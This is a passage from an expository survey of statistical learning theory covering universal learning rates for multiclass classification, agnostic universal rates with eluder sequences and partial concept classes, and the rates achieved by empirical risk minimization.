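- If one node lies above the other, every label other than * at the lower point forces the same label at the upper one. Such a label belongs to only one line, so it cannot lie on a loop.
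- If neither node lies above the other, at least one of the two labels is always *, and the drawing has no loop at all.

The criterion of Kalavasis and colleagues would assign this class a linear rate, so it cannot hold for infinitely many labels.

They had also defined a tree based on the graph dimension. In a graph-Littlestone tree, or GL tree, a node holds t points and one reference label for each. Each of its 2^t branches specifies where a function agrees with the reference labels and where it disagrees. One can convert any NL tree into a DSL tree of the same depth, and any DSL tree into a GL tree. The functions f_A have an infinite GL tree, with * as the reference label everywhere, but their rate is exponential.

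| Class | Infinite NL tree | Infinite DSL tree | Infinite GL tree | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The functions f_A | no | no | yes | e⁻ⁿ |
| Paths through a tree of pseudo-cubes | no | yes | yes | arbitrarily slow |

These differences disappear when there are finitely many labels. Kalavasis and colleagues had asked whether infinite NL trees and infinite GL trees occur in the same classes, and *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* proved that they do. Since DSL trees lie between the two, a class with an infinite tree of any one kind has infinite trees of all three kinds.

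The hard part of the proof is turning a GL tree into an NL tree. A branch of a GL tree may only require that a function disagree with the reference label at some point, so functions further down that branch can disagree in different ways. With finitely many labels, there are only finitely many ways to disagree at the points of one node, so Milliken's theorem, a version of Ramsey's theorem for trees, gives an infinite subtree in which all functions below the same branch have the same labels at that node. On the node's t points, these labels form a class of graph dimension t, so its Natarajan dimension is at least t/(5 log₂ K), where K is the number of labels. With ten labels, a 34-point node of the GL tree can produce a two-point node of the NL tree.

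### The near-linear learner

If H has no infinite DSL tree, the learner comes from a game between P_A and P_L. In round t, P_A names t points and a pseudo-cube, and P_L replies with a vector of labels. P_L wins if H does not produce the named pseudo-cube on those points. She also wins if no member of H agrees with all her replies, provided each reply belonged to that round's pseudo-cube. Without that condition, she could win at once by replying with labels that no member of H produces.

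Real data come without pseudo-cubes, so the learner has to supply them:

1. It starts with t = 1 and an empty record.
2. After each example, it goes through all the pseudo-cubes that H produces on the last t points. If adding the points, one of these pseudo-cubes and the true labels to the record lowers the ordinal value of the game, it adds them and raises t by one.
3. For any t points, it excludes every vector that would lower the value in this way for some pseudo-cube.

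The value is an ordinal and can fall only finitely often, so t eventually stops growing. After that, no excluded vector appears in the data. In the binary case, the only pseudo-cube on t points is the set of all 2^t labellings, so it was enough to exclude one labelling for every t points. Here the learner must exclude at least one vector from each pseudo-cube, and it does so because P_L can always lower the value with some reply from the pseudo-cube P_A names. The labellings that remain on any finite set of points therefore contain no pseudo-cube on t points, so their DS dimension is less than t. With infinitely many labels, the second step may run through infinitely many pseudo-cubes, so the rule is a mathematical function and not a program.

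The learner can now use any method with a uniform guarantee for classes of finite DS dimension. As in the binary case, it uses the first half of the sample to choose a batch size and train the exclusion rules. For each rule, it then applies the uniform method to the points in the second half and the test point, using as the class all labellings of these points that the rule does not exclude.

The uniform guarantee, however, assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but the training data here can never include the test point, whose label is unknown. The paper's solution is to train on a random draw of about half as many examples as are available. Even if the test point were among the candidates, the draw would miss it at least half of the time, so leaving it out at most doubles the error.

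Let r(n, d) be the expected error that the uniform method guarantees with n examples for classes of DS dimension at most d. The majority vote then has expected error at most

C·e^(−cn) + 32·r(⌈n/4⌉, d₀),

where C, c and d₀ depend on the distribution. A uniform rate for every class of finite DS dimension thus becomes a universal rate for every class without an infinite DSL tree, including classes whose own DS dimension is infinite.

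The best uniform rate in 2023, from Brukhim and colleagues, was of order d^(3/2)·(log² n)/n. The logarithm in the table of rates comes only from this bound. Between ten thousand and a million examples, 1/n falls by a factor of 100, but (log² n)/n falls by a factor of only 44. The paper left open whether the upper or the lower bound was too weak.

### Removing the logarithm

Pabbaraju (2026) proved the upper bound in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* by showing that the one-inclusion predictor for many labels is as good as the one for two, with the DS dimension in place of the VC dimension.

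The key quantity is the density of a finite list of labellings. Each edge of the one-inclusion graph contributes its number of labellings minus one, and the density is the total divided by the number of labellings in the list. The hexagon has six edges of two labellings each, so its density is 6/6 = 1. The list of all nine labellings of two points with three labels has six edges of three labellings each, so its density is 12/9 = 4/3. If every part of a list has density at most d, one can choose a labelling from each edge so that the predictor errs on at most d of the n points when each in turn is the test point.

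Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2014 that the density is at most a constant times the DS dimension, for any number of points and labels. They proved this only with an extra factor of log K. Pabbaraju showed that the density is at most the DS dimension itself.

The proof uses linear algebra. Let W be a finite set of labellings of n points, with numbers as labels, and let d be its DS dimension. The real-valued functions on W form a vector space of dimension |W|. They include every product of powers of the coordinates, such as w₁²w₃. *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* had shown that the products involving at most d coordinates span the space.

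This spanning result follows by induction on n. If n ≤ d, all products are allowed, and polynomial interpolation gives every function. If n > d, W cannot be a pseudo-cube, so some labelling h in W has no neighbour at some point i. A function that equals 1 at h and 0 at the other members of W then need not depend on the i-th coordinate, because no other member agrees with h at all the remaining points. By induction, it is a linear combination of allowed products of the other coordinates. Removing h from W and repeating this step until W is empty gives |W| linearly independent functions, which therefore span the space.

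Pabbaraju's argument takes a basis of |W| such products and looks at each point i in turn:

1. Let Nᵢ be the number of edges whose labellings differ only at point i. The functions that are constant on each of these edges form a subspace of dimension Nᵢ.
2. A product that does not involve wᵢ is constant on these edges. The basis therefore contains at most Nᵢ such products, and at least |W| − Nᵢ of its members involve wᵢ.
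3. Each member of the basis involves at most d coordinates. Adding up over all points gives

Σᵢ (|W| − Nᵢ) ≤ d·|W|.

The left side is the sum of |e| − 1 over all edges e, because the Nᵢ edges at point i partition W. Dividing both sides by |W| shows that the density is at most d. For the hexagon, N₁ = N₂ = 3, and the inequality is 6 ≤ 12.

The spanning result also limits how many labellings a list can contain. If n points have k possible labels each and the DS dimension is d, there are at most Σᵢ C(n, i)·(k − 1)ⁱ labellings, where i runs from 0 to d. For two labels this is the classical VC dimension bound. For two points with DS dimension 1 it gives 2k − 1, the largest number of lines in a drawing without loops, which is 199 when k = 100. A list of Natarajan dimension 1 only has to avoid loops of four lines, and it can have on the order of k^(3/2) labellings, or about a thousand for the same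 k.

The predictor errs on at most d of n points, so its expected error is at most d/n. Substituting this into the bound in *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* makes the second term about 128·d₀/n, with no logarithm. Pabbaraju concludes that for every countable label set, the optimal rate is exactly one of exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

The same work proves that, in the uniform theory, the number of examples needed for error ε with probability 1 − δ is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best previous upper bound grew as d^(3/2), which is ten times d when d = 100.

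Pabbaraju's theorem also covers list learning, in which the learner names ℓ labels and is right if the true one is among them. The corresponding dimension requires each vector of a pseudo-cube to have at least ℓ neighbours at every point. On the hexagon, a learner that may name two labels never errs at x′ once it has seen x, because only two labels remain possible. The number of examples again has order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is now the dimension for lists of length ℓ. The theorem's consequence for universal rates applies only to single predictions.

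Noise brings the Natarajan dimension back even when there are infinitely many labels. To come within ε of the best error in the class, the number of examples required is, up to logarithmic factors,

d/ε + (N + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d is the DS dimension and N the Natarajan dimension. As ε shrinks, the second term dominates. So the DS dimension determines whether a class is learnable, while the Natarajan dimension has more influence on the cost of high accuracy.

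### Uncountably many labels

*Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* left uncountable label sets open and named measurability as the likely main difficulty. In the online game, labels may come from any Polish space, such as the real line, and some learner still makes only finitely many mistakes if there is no infinite Littlestone tree. But a rate also requires the learner's errors to have well-defined probabilities. For countable label sets, the proof ensures this by going through a fixed list of the labels and taking the first that does not lower the ordinal dimension. An uncountable set has no such list. The learner for linear rates has the same problem, because it relies on there being only countably many pseudo-cubes.

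For some classes with uncountably many labels, no learner can guarantee even that its error goes to zero. Let H be the set of all continuous functions from [0, 1] to the real numbers, let the objects be uniform on [0, 1], and choose the target as a random path of Brownian motion. After any finite number of examples, the value of the path at a new point still has a normal distribution with positive variance, so any prediction is correct with probability zero. For almost every path, the learner's expected error is therefore 1 at every sample size, although the path belongs to H. This cannot happen with countably many labels, because a universally consistent learner always exists. A classification for uncountable label sets would need at least one case beyond the three in the trichotomy.

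## Noisy data

The rates so far, for two labels and for many, hold only for realizable distributions, and many real problems are not realizable. For example, two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes, and no function of the test results can predict both correctly. In the agnostic setting, P can be any distribution, so labels may be noisy and H may fit the true pattern badly. In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran determined the optimal universal rates for yes-or-no labels in this setting. The rates still depend on the same two kinds of infinite tree, but two of the rates change, and finite classes have a separate rate.

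### Excess error

With noisy labels even the best classifier makes mistakes, so the learner's error need not go to zero. The theory instead follows the excess error, which is the learner's expected error minus the lowest error attainable in H:

E[er(ĥₙ)] − inf er(h), where h ranges over H.

The definition of a universal rate is the same, except that the bound must hold for every distribution P, not only for realizable ones.

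The excess error can be negative, because the learner may output a classifier outside H. Suppose the objects are uniform on [0, 1], the label is 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, and H consists of the thresholds on the real line. The best threshold predicts 0 everywhere on [0, 1] and has error 0.2. As the sample grows, the error of a nearest-neighbour rule approaches 0, so its excess error approaches −0.2.

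In PAC theory, noise slows the best worst-case rate from V/n to √(V/n) when the VC dimension V is finite and positive. When V is infinite, the worst-case excess error does not go to zero. Hanneke and Moran credit these results to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Talagrand.

A single point x shows where the square root comes from. Suppose x has label 1 with probability either ½ + γ or ½ − γ, and H contains a classifier for each label. Predicting the less likely label gives an excess error of 2γ. If the learner predicts the majority label in the sample, it chooses wrongly with probability at most e^(−2γ²n), by Hoeffding's inequality. For γ = 0.1, the excess error is about 0.0044 after 100 examples and below 10⁻⁹ after 1,000. But if γ changes with n and is about 0.375/√n, the excess error is about 0.17/√n, which is 0.017 at 100 examples and 0.0054 at 1,000. So here too every fixed distribution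 has an exponential curve, but the upper envelope of these curves falls only as 1/√n.

The worst case is less severe when τ, the lowest error in the class, is small. Ignoring the dependence on failure probability, *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* gives a learner whose error is at most 2.1τ plus a term of order √(τV/n) + V/n. When τ = 0, the bound reduces to the familiar V/n rate.

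Because of the factor 2.1, this is not a bound on the excess error. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* leaves open whether a similar learner could lower the factor to 1.

### The rates without realizability

The table compares the universal rates of Hanneke and Moran with those for realizable data and with the uniform rates. In the table, H has at least three members and satisfies the usual measurability condition.

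| Class H | Universal, realizable | Universal, agnostic | Uniform, realizable | Uniform, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e⁻ⁿ | e^(−o(n)) | 1/n if V is finite, otherwise none | 1/√n if V is finite, otherwise none |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | 1/n if V is finite, otherwise none | 1/√n if V is finite, otherwise none |
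| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | none | none |

The last row follows from known results. A universally consistent learner's excess error tends to zero or below on every distribution, and the lower bound for realizable data already rules out any guaranteed rate.

The notation o(n) stands for any function that becomes negligible compared with n, and o(n^(−1/2)) for any function that becomes negligible compared with 1/√n. The two new entries are therefore families of rates, and each needs its own definition:

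- H has optimal rate e^(−o(n)), or a *near-exponential* rate, if for every function ψ(n) = o(n) some learner achieves the rate e^(−ψ(n)), while for every learner there are a function ψ(n) = o(n) and a distribution on which the excess error is at least e^(−ψ(n)) for infinitely many n.
- H has optimal rate o(n^(−1/2)), or a *super-root* rate, if one learner has excess error o(n^(−1/2)) on every distribution, while no learner achieves any fixed rate R(n) = o(n^(−1/2)) on all of them.

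In the near-exponential case, the learner may depend on the target ψ. There is one learner for e^(−√n) and another for e^(−n/ln n), but none achieves e^(−cn) on every distribution, even with a constant c that varies with the distribution. The permitted targets are slower than exponential only in the limit. For example, e^(−n/ln n) is permitted and e^(−n/1000) is not, but the first is smaller for every n up to e^1000.

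In the super-root case, a single learner works for all distributions. On each one, √n times its excess error goes to zero or below, but no single speed of convergence holds for all of them.

### Finite classes

For a finite class, ERM keeps its exponential rate under noise, as Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, proved. Let ε be the smallest positive excess error of any member of H. ERM can choose a member with positive excess error only if the error rate of some classifier on the sample differs from its true error by at least ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the probability of this is at most

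2|H|e^(−ε²n/2).

The exponent in the bound for noisy data contains ε² instead of the ε in the noise-free bound. With |H| = 1000 and ε = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 at 6,081 examples, compared with 135 for realizable data.

No learner can achieve a rate faster than e⁻ⁿ, even if H has only two members. Suppose every example is a point x where the two disagree, and its label is 1 with probability either 2/3 or 1/3. For every n ≥ 5, any learner has an excess error above e⁻ⁿ/3 in at least one of these two cases, so in one of them this happens for infinitely many n. The bound holds even for a class consisting of a classifier and its opposite, which is trivial to learn without noise.

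### Eluder sequences

Infinite classes lose the exact exponential rate because they all contain an infinite eluder sequence. For a class H, this is a sequence of labelled points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … such that, for every i, some member hᵢ of H is right on all the points before xᵢ and wrong on xᵢ. The name comes from the eluder dimension, a related measure of complexity that Russo and Van Roy introduced, according to *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021).

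To build such a sequence for thresholds on the positive integers, start with a point on which some thresholds disagree, such as 5. Label 1 would leave only the thresholds 1 to 5, while label 0 leaves all the thresholds from 6 on. Choose label 0, so that infinitely many remain. These thresholds disagree only at points from 6 on, so the next point must be one of those, and again only label 0 leaves infinitely many. If one starts at 1 and always takes the smallest possible point, the result is

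(1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), …

Here hᵢ is the threshold at i, which correctly outputs 0 at the points 1, …, i − 1 and wrongly outputs 1 at i.

*The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) showed that every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence. The construction is the same. As long as infinitely many members of H remain, two of them disagree at some point, and at least one of the two labels there is consistent with infinitely many of the remaining members. A finite class cannot have such a sequence, because it requires infinitely many distinct functions h₁, h₂, ….

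An infinite Littlestone tree is a much stronger structure than an infinite eluder sequence. Every infinite branch of such a tree is an eluder sequence, since at each node some member of H follows the branch up to that point and then takes the other edge. In the eluder sequence for thresholds on the positive integers, only one branch continues forever, because after labels 0 at 1, …, i − 1 and label 1 at i, only the threshold at i is left.

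### Why infinite classes lose the exact exponential rate

The lower bound uses a main distribution P₀ and an alternative Pᵢ for each i. For thresholds on the positive integers, all of these distributions give the point j probability 2⁻ʲ. Under P₀, each label is 1 with probability β and 0 otherwise, where the noise level β is a fixed number between 0 and ½. The best prediction is 0 everywhere, and thresholds far to the right come arbitrarily close to it. Under Pᵢ, the labels of the points 1, …, i − 1 have the same noise as before, but every point from i on has label 1. The best classifier for Pᵢ is the threshold at i.

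Let p = 2⁻ⁱ be the probability of the point i. The points from i on have total probability 2p, so a sample of size n contains about 2pn of them, and more than 4pn only with small probability. If noise happens to give all of these examples the label 1, a sample from P₀ looks exactly like a sample from Pᵢ. This has probability of at least about

β^(4pn).

Any learner whose excess error goes to zero on Pᵢ must, for large n, usually predict 1 at the point i when the data look like this. Under P₀ that prediction is a mistake, and it costs an excess error of at least (1 − 2β)p. Once n is large enough for the learner to have nearly learned Pᵢ, its excess error on P₀ is therefore at least

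½(1 − 2β)·p·β^(4pn).

For each fixed i, this lower bound decays exponentially in n. With β = 0.1, the constant c in its exponent is 0.29 for i = 5, 0.0090 for i = 10 and 0.00028 for i = 15. These bounds all apply to the same distribution P₀, each once n is large enough, so no exponential rate with a fixed c > 0 holds for P₀. The proof lets i grow slowly with n, so that p tends to zero. The exponent then becomes negligible compared with n, and the lower bound has the form e^(−o(n)).

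This conflict between P₀ and Pᵢ does not arise without noise. If all labels under P₀ are 0, a sample from P₀ could also have come from Pᵢ only if it contains no point with index i or higher. Such samples are exponentially rare under Pᵢ, so the learner can predict 0 on them by default and still have an exponential rate on both distributions. With noise, some samples from P₀ look like typical samples from Pᵢ, and the learner cannot ignore those.

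The bound holds even when the noise is weak, since the argument works for β = 0.001 as well as for 0.1. Hanneke and Moran note that the bound holds under Massart's condition, which keeps the probability of a wrong label below a fixed number less than ½. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* shows that most infinite classes also cannot have an exactly exponential rate in regression with squared loss and no restriction on the distribution.

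### A learner for near-exponential rates

If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, a majority vote of online learners trained on batches has an exponential rate on realizable data. Noise breaks this method in two places. The batches are no longer realizable, and even a perfect batch classifier makes mistakes on the test data. For a target ψ(n) = o(n), Hanneke and Moran repair it as follows:

1. Split the sample into thirds, and train a universally consistent learner on the first third.
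2. For every batch size b, cut the first third into batches of b examples and discard their labels. For each batch, run the online learner on all 2ᵇ possible labellings, and keep the resulting classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the second third.
3. Choose the smallest b for which at least nine tenths of the kept classifiers are no worse on the second third, up to a tolerance, than any classifier kept for a larger batch size. Take the majority vote of the classifiers for this b.
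4. Compare the vote with the consistent learner on the last third. Output the vote unless its error rate there is higher by more than √(6ψ(n)/n).

The first and last steps deal with distributions where no member of H comes close to the Bayes error, as in the threshold example with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The consistent learner eventually beats every member of H by a fixed margin, and the comparison on the last third detects this. The excess error is then negative for large n, which satisfies any rate.

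Otherwise, the best error in H equals the Bayes error. Some classifier h*, possibly outside H, then has the Bayes error, and members of H approximate h* as closely as one likes. If every object x had the label h*(x), the data would be realizable. The learner does not know h*, but one of the 2ᵇ labellings of each batch agrees with it. For a large enough b, the online learner trained on that labelling produces an optimal classifier with probability above 99%. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar relabelling technique.

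A batch produces only finitely many classifiers, so there is a gap between the error rates of the optimal ones and the rest. When n is large, the second third of the data is large enough to reveal that gap. The final vote is also optimal, because optimal classifiers can disagree with h* only where both labels are equally likely, and there either prediction is equally good. The procedure fails with probability at most 5e^(−ψ(n)) plus terms that fall exponentially in n.

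The tolerance in the third step explains why the learner has to know ψ. When it compares batch size b with a larger size b′, the tolerance is

2√(3(ψ(n) + b′ + ln n)/n).

A more ambitious target needs a larger tolerance, because the learner must be more certain before it abandons a classifier. But the learner may miss any improvement smaller than the tolerance. If ψ(n) were proportional to n, the tolerance would never shrink, and on some distributions the learner would keep a suboptimal classifier forever. Since ψ(n) = o(n), the tolerance goes to zero and eventually falls below any improvement of fixed size.

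The tolerance can take a very long time to shrink. After a million examples, it is about 0.11 for the target rate e^(−√n) and about 0.93 for e^(−n/ln n). For the second rate, it reaches 0.1 only at n ≈ e^1200. The learner serves only to prove that the rate is achievable, because it is far too slow to run on data. With 300 examples, its largest batch has 100 points and therefore 2^100 labellings.

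### Just below the square root

If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, no learner can guarantee a fixed rate faster than 1/√n. The proof again picks a random branch of the tree and puts all the probability on its nodes. This time each node's label is noisy and only slightly biased towards the edge that the branch takes.

Suppose a node has probability p. About pn of the n examples fall on it, and it takes about 1/γ² tosses to find out which way a coin of bias γ leans. If γ is about 1/√(pn), the learner still has a constant probability of choosing the wrong label. A wrong label costs 2γp, so the node adds an excess error of order

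p/√(pn) = √(p/n).

A node with probability p can contribute an excess error of about √(p/n). For p = 0.01 and n = 10,000 this is about 0.001, while 1/√n is 0.01. An error of order 1/√n at infinitely many sample sizes would require infinitely many nodes on the branch with probabilities above a fixed positive number, which is impossible because the probabilities sum to 1. So p must go to zero along the branch, and the construction always falls short of order 1/√n. It can come as close as one likes, because the next hard sample size can be as large as necessary. For any function φ(n) = o(n^(−1/2)), Hanneke and Moran obtain a distribution with excess error of at least φ(n)/30 for infinitely many n.

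An eluder sequence would not be enough for this argument, because the learner can guess the default label yᵢ at every point it has not yet learned. In a tree, both labels remain possible at every node.

The matching upper bound depends on how often two classifiers disagree. If they disagree with probability σ², only about σ²n of the n examples help to compare them, and the difference between their measured error rates fluctuates by order σ/√n. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes therefore has excess error smaller than order 1/√n if its choice approaches an optimal classifier as n grows, so that σ goes to zero.

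Hanneke and Xu proved that in a class of finite VC dimension, nearly optimal classifiers are close to an optimal one, and so ERM has a super-root rate. If a sequence of classifiers approached the optimal error but stayed far from every optimal classifier, then by compactness a subsequence would converge to an optimal classifier, which is a contradiction. But a class without an infinite VCL tree may have infinite VC dimension, and then the learner has to work with something other than H.

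### Partial concept classes

A partial concept is a function from the domain to {0, 1, *}, where * means undefined. One example is a threshold with a margin, which equals 0 up to t − γ, equals 1 from t + γ on, and is undefined in between. A partial concept class is a set of such functions. It shatters a set of points if its members produce every labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

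Filling in the undefined values turns a partial class into an ordinary one, and *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) calls this extension a "disambiguation". However, filling them in can make a learnable class unlearnable. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a result by Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran, who found an easily learned partial class that no ordinary class of bounded VC dimension can represent.

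The learner for linear rates uses pattern-avoidance functions, which exclude one labelling for every k points. The partial concepts defined on finitely many points that contain no excluded pattern form a partial class of VC dimension at most k − 1, even when H has infinite VC dimension. Under noise, the learner again tries all 2ᵇ labellings of each batch and merges the resulting partial classes into one, whose VC dimension is at most of order b.

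For realizable data, the one-inclusion graph predictor then achieves a linear rate. For noisy data, no comparable result existed. The best uniform bound for partial classes, due to Alon and colleagues, was of order √(V log²(n)/n), which is worse than 1/√n, and whether the logarithm is necessary remains open. Hanneke and Moran needed only the case in which the class can match the Bayes error on any sample, and for this case they analysed a simple rule called transductive ERM:

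1. List all the labellings that the partial class allows for the n training points and the test point together.
2. Choose the labelling with the fewest mistakes on the first half of the training examples, and ignore the labels of the second half.
3. Predict the label that this labelling gives to the test point.

For thresholds on the real line, the excluded pattern is a 1 to the left of a 0. With 100 training examples, the list has 102 labellings, and the rule picks the one with the fewest mistakes on 50 of the examples. The learner ignores the other 50 labels so that the test point has the same status as those 50 points. Its expected error at the test point then equals its expected average error on these 51 points, which the proof can analyse using only the sample.

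The proof has to stay within the sample because a partial concept may be undefined at almost every point outside it. In that case, the probability that two partial concepts disagree on a new object has no useful meaning, and the compactness argument for ordinary classes fails. The proof instead measures disagreement as the fraction of sample points where two labellings differ, and has to show that every nearly optimal labelling of the sample is close to a much better one.

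To do this, it treats the sample as the beginning of an infinite sequence. A labelling of the first n points is nearly optimal if its excess error is at most about 1/√n, up to a logarithm. For a fixed m, the nearly optimal labellings of the first n points produce a set of patterns on the first m points. Only finitely many such sets are possible, so once n is large enough, every set that appears occurs for infinitely many n. The same set therefore recurs at some sample size of order n² or more, where nearly optimal labellings have an excess error of at most about 1/n.

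Restricting one of those later labellings to the first n points gives a labelling that is almost as good and agrees with the original on the first m points. With high probability, two labellings that agree on the first m points disagree on only a small fraction of the rest. As n grows, m can grow too, and this fraction goes to zero. The excess error is therefore o(n^(−1/2)). It is also at most a constant times √(V/n) for every n, where V is the VC dimension of the partial class.

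## What empirical risk minimization achieves

The learners that achieve the optimal universal rates use batches, votes and winning strategies for infinite games. ERM is far simpler, and in PAC theory it is close to optimal. A class is PAC learnable exactly when every ERM rule learns it. On noise-free data, any ERM rule comes within a logarithmic factor of the best uniform rate, and on noisy data it matches the best rate up to a constant. Bousquet and colleagues showed with two examples that this near-optimality does not carry over to universal rates.

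### An exponential class on which ERM can be arbitrarily slow

In the first example, the domain has a block of 2ⁱ points for each positive integer i. Each function in the class equals 1 on at least half of the points of one block and 0 everywhere else. The optimal rate for this class is exponential, as it is for the class of all subsets of a single block. A learner achieves this rate by predicting 1 only at points it has already seen with label 1.

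Now suppose that every label is 0. The all-zero function is not in the class, so an ERM rule has to pick a block and put 1s on at least half of its points, none of which may be in the sample. A bad rule goes through a fixed list of blocks and uses the first one that is still at least half unseen. For the target rate R(n) = 1/log₂(2n), the list can begin like this:

| Examples n | Points in the block | Probability of the block | Expected examples in the block | R(n) |
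|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 1/2 | 64 | 1/8 |
| 32,768 | 32,768 | 1/4 | 8,192 | 1/16 |
| 2³¹ | 2³⁰ | 1/8 | 2²⁸ | 1/32 |

The distribution is uniform within each block. In every row, the expected number of examples in the block is a quarter of its points. By Markov's inequality, the actual number is at most twice that with probability at least 1/2, so at least half of the block is unseen. The rule then stops at this block or at an earlier, more probable one, and errs on at least half of the block where it stops. In the first row, the error is therefore at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2, so the expected error is at least 1/8. In each row, the expected error is at least R(n).

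The same construction works for every rate function R. The list of blocks depends on R, so each rate has a different bad rule.

### Consistent without a rate

The class of all classifiers on the positive integers is the opposite example. It requires arbitrarily slow rates, but every ERM rule converges on it. For any δ > 0, some finite set of integers carries all but δ of the probability. Once the sample contains every integer in that set, a classifier that fits noise-free data has error at most δ. With noisy labels, ERM predicts the majority label at each integer in the sample.

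This class has the universal Glivenko-Cantelli property, which means that for every distribution, the largest difference over all h in H between the error rate of h on a sample of size n and its true error tends to zero in probability as n grows. The speed of convergence may depend on the distribution. If it must be the same for all distributions, the property is called the uniform Glivenko-Cantelli property, and it holds exactly for PAC learnable classes. When the largest difference is at most s, the excess error of ERM is at most 2s, so the universal property makes every ERM rule consistent.

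Bousquet and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but a counterexample in Hanneke and Xu's 2024 paper shows that the converse fails. Let H contain the functions on [0, 1] that equal 1 at only finitely many points and 0 elsewhere. If the objects are uniform and all labels are 0, the function that equals 1 exactly at the sample points is wrong on the whole sample but has true error zero, so the largest difference between sample error and true error is always 1. Yet every ERM rule learns this class, because points of positive probability behave like the integers in the previous example, and all members of H have the same error on the rest of the domain. This is no longer true if the all-ones function is added to H. If the objects are uniform and all labels are 1, an ERM rule may then output the function that equals 1 only at the sample points, which has true error 1 at every n. Hanneke and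 Xu leave open which classes every ERM rule can learn.

### The four rates on noise-free data

Hanneke and Xu define a class's learning rate by its worst ERM rule. For each distribution, an upper bound must hold for every ERM rule with the same constants, while a lower bound needs only one ERM rule that learns that slowly. They found that classes with at least three members have only four possible rates: e⁻ⁿ, 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow.

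Three kinds of infinite sequence determine the rate. Each consists of points labelled by some target function h, and every finite part must agree with some function in H.

- In an *eluder sequence*, for each point some member of H is right on all earlier points and wrong on that one.
- A *star-eluder sequence* comes in groups of 1, 2, 3, … points. For each point, some member of H is right on all earlier groups and on the rest of its own group, and wrong on that point.
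- A *VC-eluder sequence* comes in groups of the same sizes, and the members of H that are right on all earlier groups shatter the next one.

The worst ERM rule has an exponential rate if H is finite, or equivalently if H has no infinite eluder sequence. Its rate is 1/n if H has an infinite eluder sequence but no infinite star-eluder sequence, and log(n)/n if H has an infinite star-eluder sequence but no infinite VC-eluder sequence. If H has an infinite VC-eluder sequence, the rate is arbitrarily slow, and some ERM rules may not converge at all.

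An infinite VC-eluder sequence exists exactly when the VC dimension is infinite. If it is infinite, the sequence can start from any point. At least one of the point's two labels leaves a subclass of infinite VC dimension, because the union of two classes of finite VC dimension also has finite VC dimension. That subclass shatters two further points, and at least one of their four labellings again leaves infinite VC dimension. The construction continues in the same way with three points, then four. Many more classes are slow for ERM than for the best learner because this construction needs only one labelling to continue at each step, while a VCL tree needs every labelling of a node to continue.

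| Class | Best learner | Worst ERM rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds on the positive integers | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Functions that equal 1 at exactly one positive integer | e⁻ⁿ | log(n)/n |
| Functions that equal 1 on at least half of one block | e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily slow |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n |
| Intervals on the real line | 1/n | log(n)/n |
| Subsets of a single block, plus real thresholds | 1/n | arbitrarily slow |

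Hanneke and Xu also give a version of the theorem for each target function. Thresholds on the positive integers have an infinite eluder sequence only for the all-zero target, so every ERM rule has an exponential rate if the true labelling is a threshold in the class.

The theorem is specific to two labels. Suppose there are only two objects. Every function in the class labels the first object 0, and for each positive integer, one function gives the second object that label. This class is infinite, but one labeled example of the second object identifies the function, so every ERM rule learns at an exponential rate.

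### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose the objects are uniform on [0, 1], all labels are 0, and H consists of the intervals. An ERM rule may output any interval that contains no training example, and the worst one fills the largest gap between neighbouring examples. The n examples cut [0, 1] into n + 1 gaps of average length 1/(n + 1), but the expected length of the largest is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)) / (n + 1),

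which is about ln(n)/n. For thresholds, the data leave the rule free only in the one gap that contains the true threshold. If the threshold is ½, the worst rule has an expected error of about 1.5/(n + 1).

| Examples | Worst ERM, thresholds | Worst ERM, intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0075 |
| 10,000 | 0.00015 | 0.00098 |

The same effect occurs on a discrete domain with functions that equal 1 at a single point. If all labels are 0 and the objects are uniform on m points, ERM can err until the sample contains every point. This is the coupon collector's problem, which takes about m ln m draws for large m and 519 on average for m = 100. After n examples, a domain of about n/ln n points typically still has a point missing from the sample, and an error there adds about ln(n)/n to the error rate.

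This distribution changes with n, but the lower bound needs a single distribution that works for infinitely many n. One can build it on the groups of a star-eluder sequence, skipping most of them. Give a group of k points a total probability q, spread evenly, with k at least 1/q. It takes about n = (k/q)·ln k examples to see all of its points, and until then the worst empirical risk minimizer can have an error of q/k = ln(k)/n. Since n is at most k² ln k, this error is at least ln(n)/(3n). The function that errs at the missing point may also mislabel points in later groups, so those groups must have a total probability of at most 1/n to be absent from the sample.

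In a VC-eluder sequence each group of points is shattered, so a rule can be wrong at every point in a group that is missing from the sample. Its error is the total probability of those missing points, which can be as large as a slow rate requires if the group is big enough.

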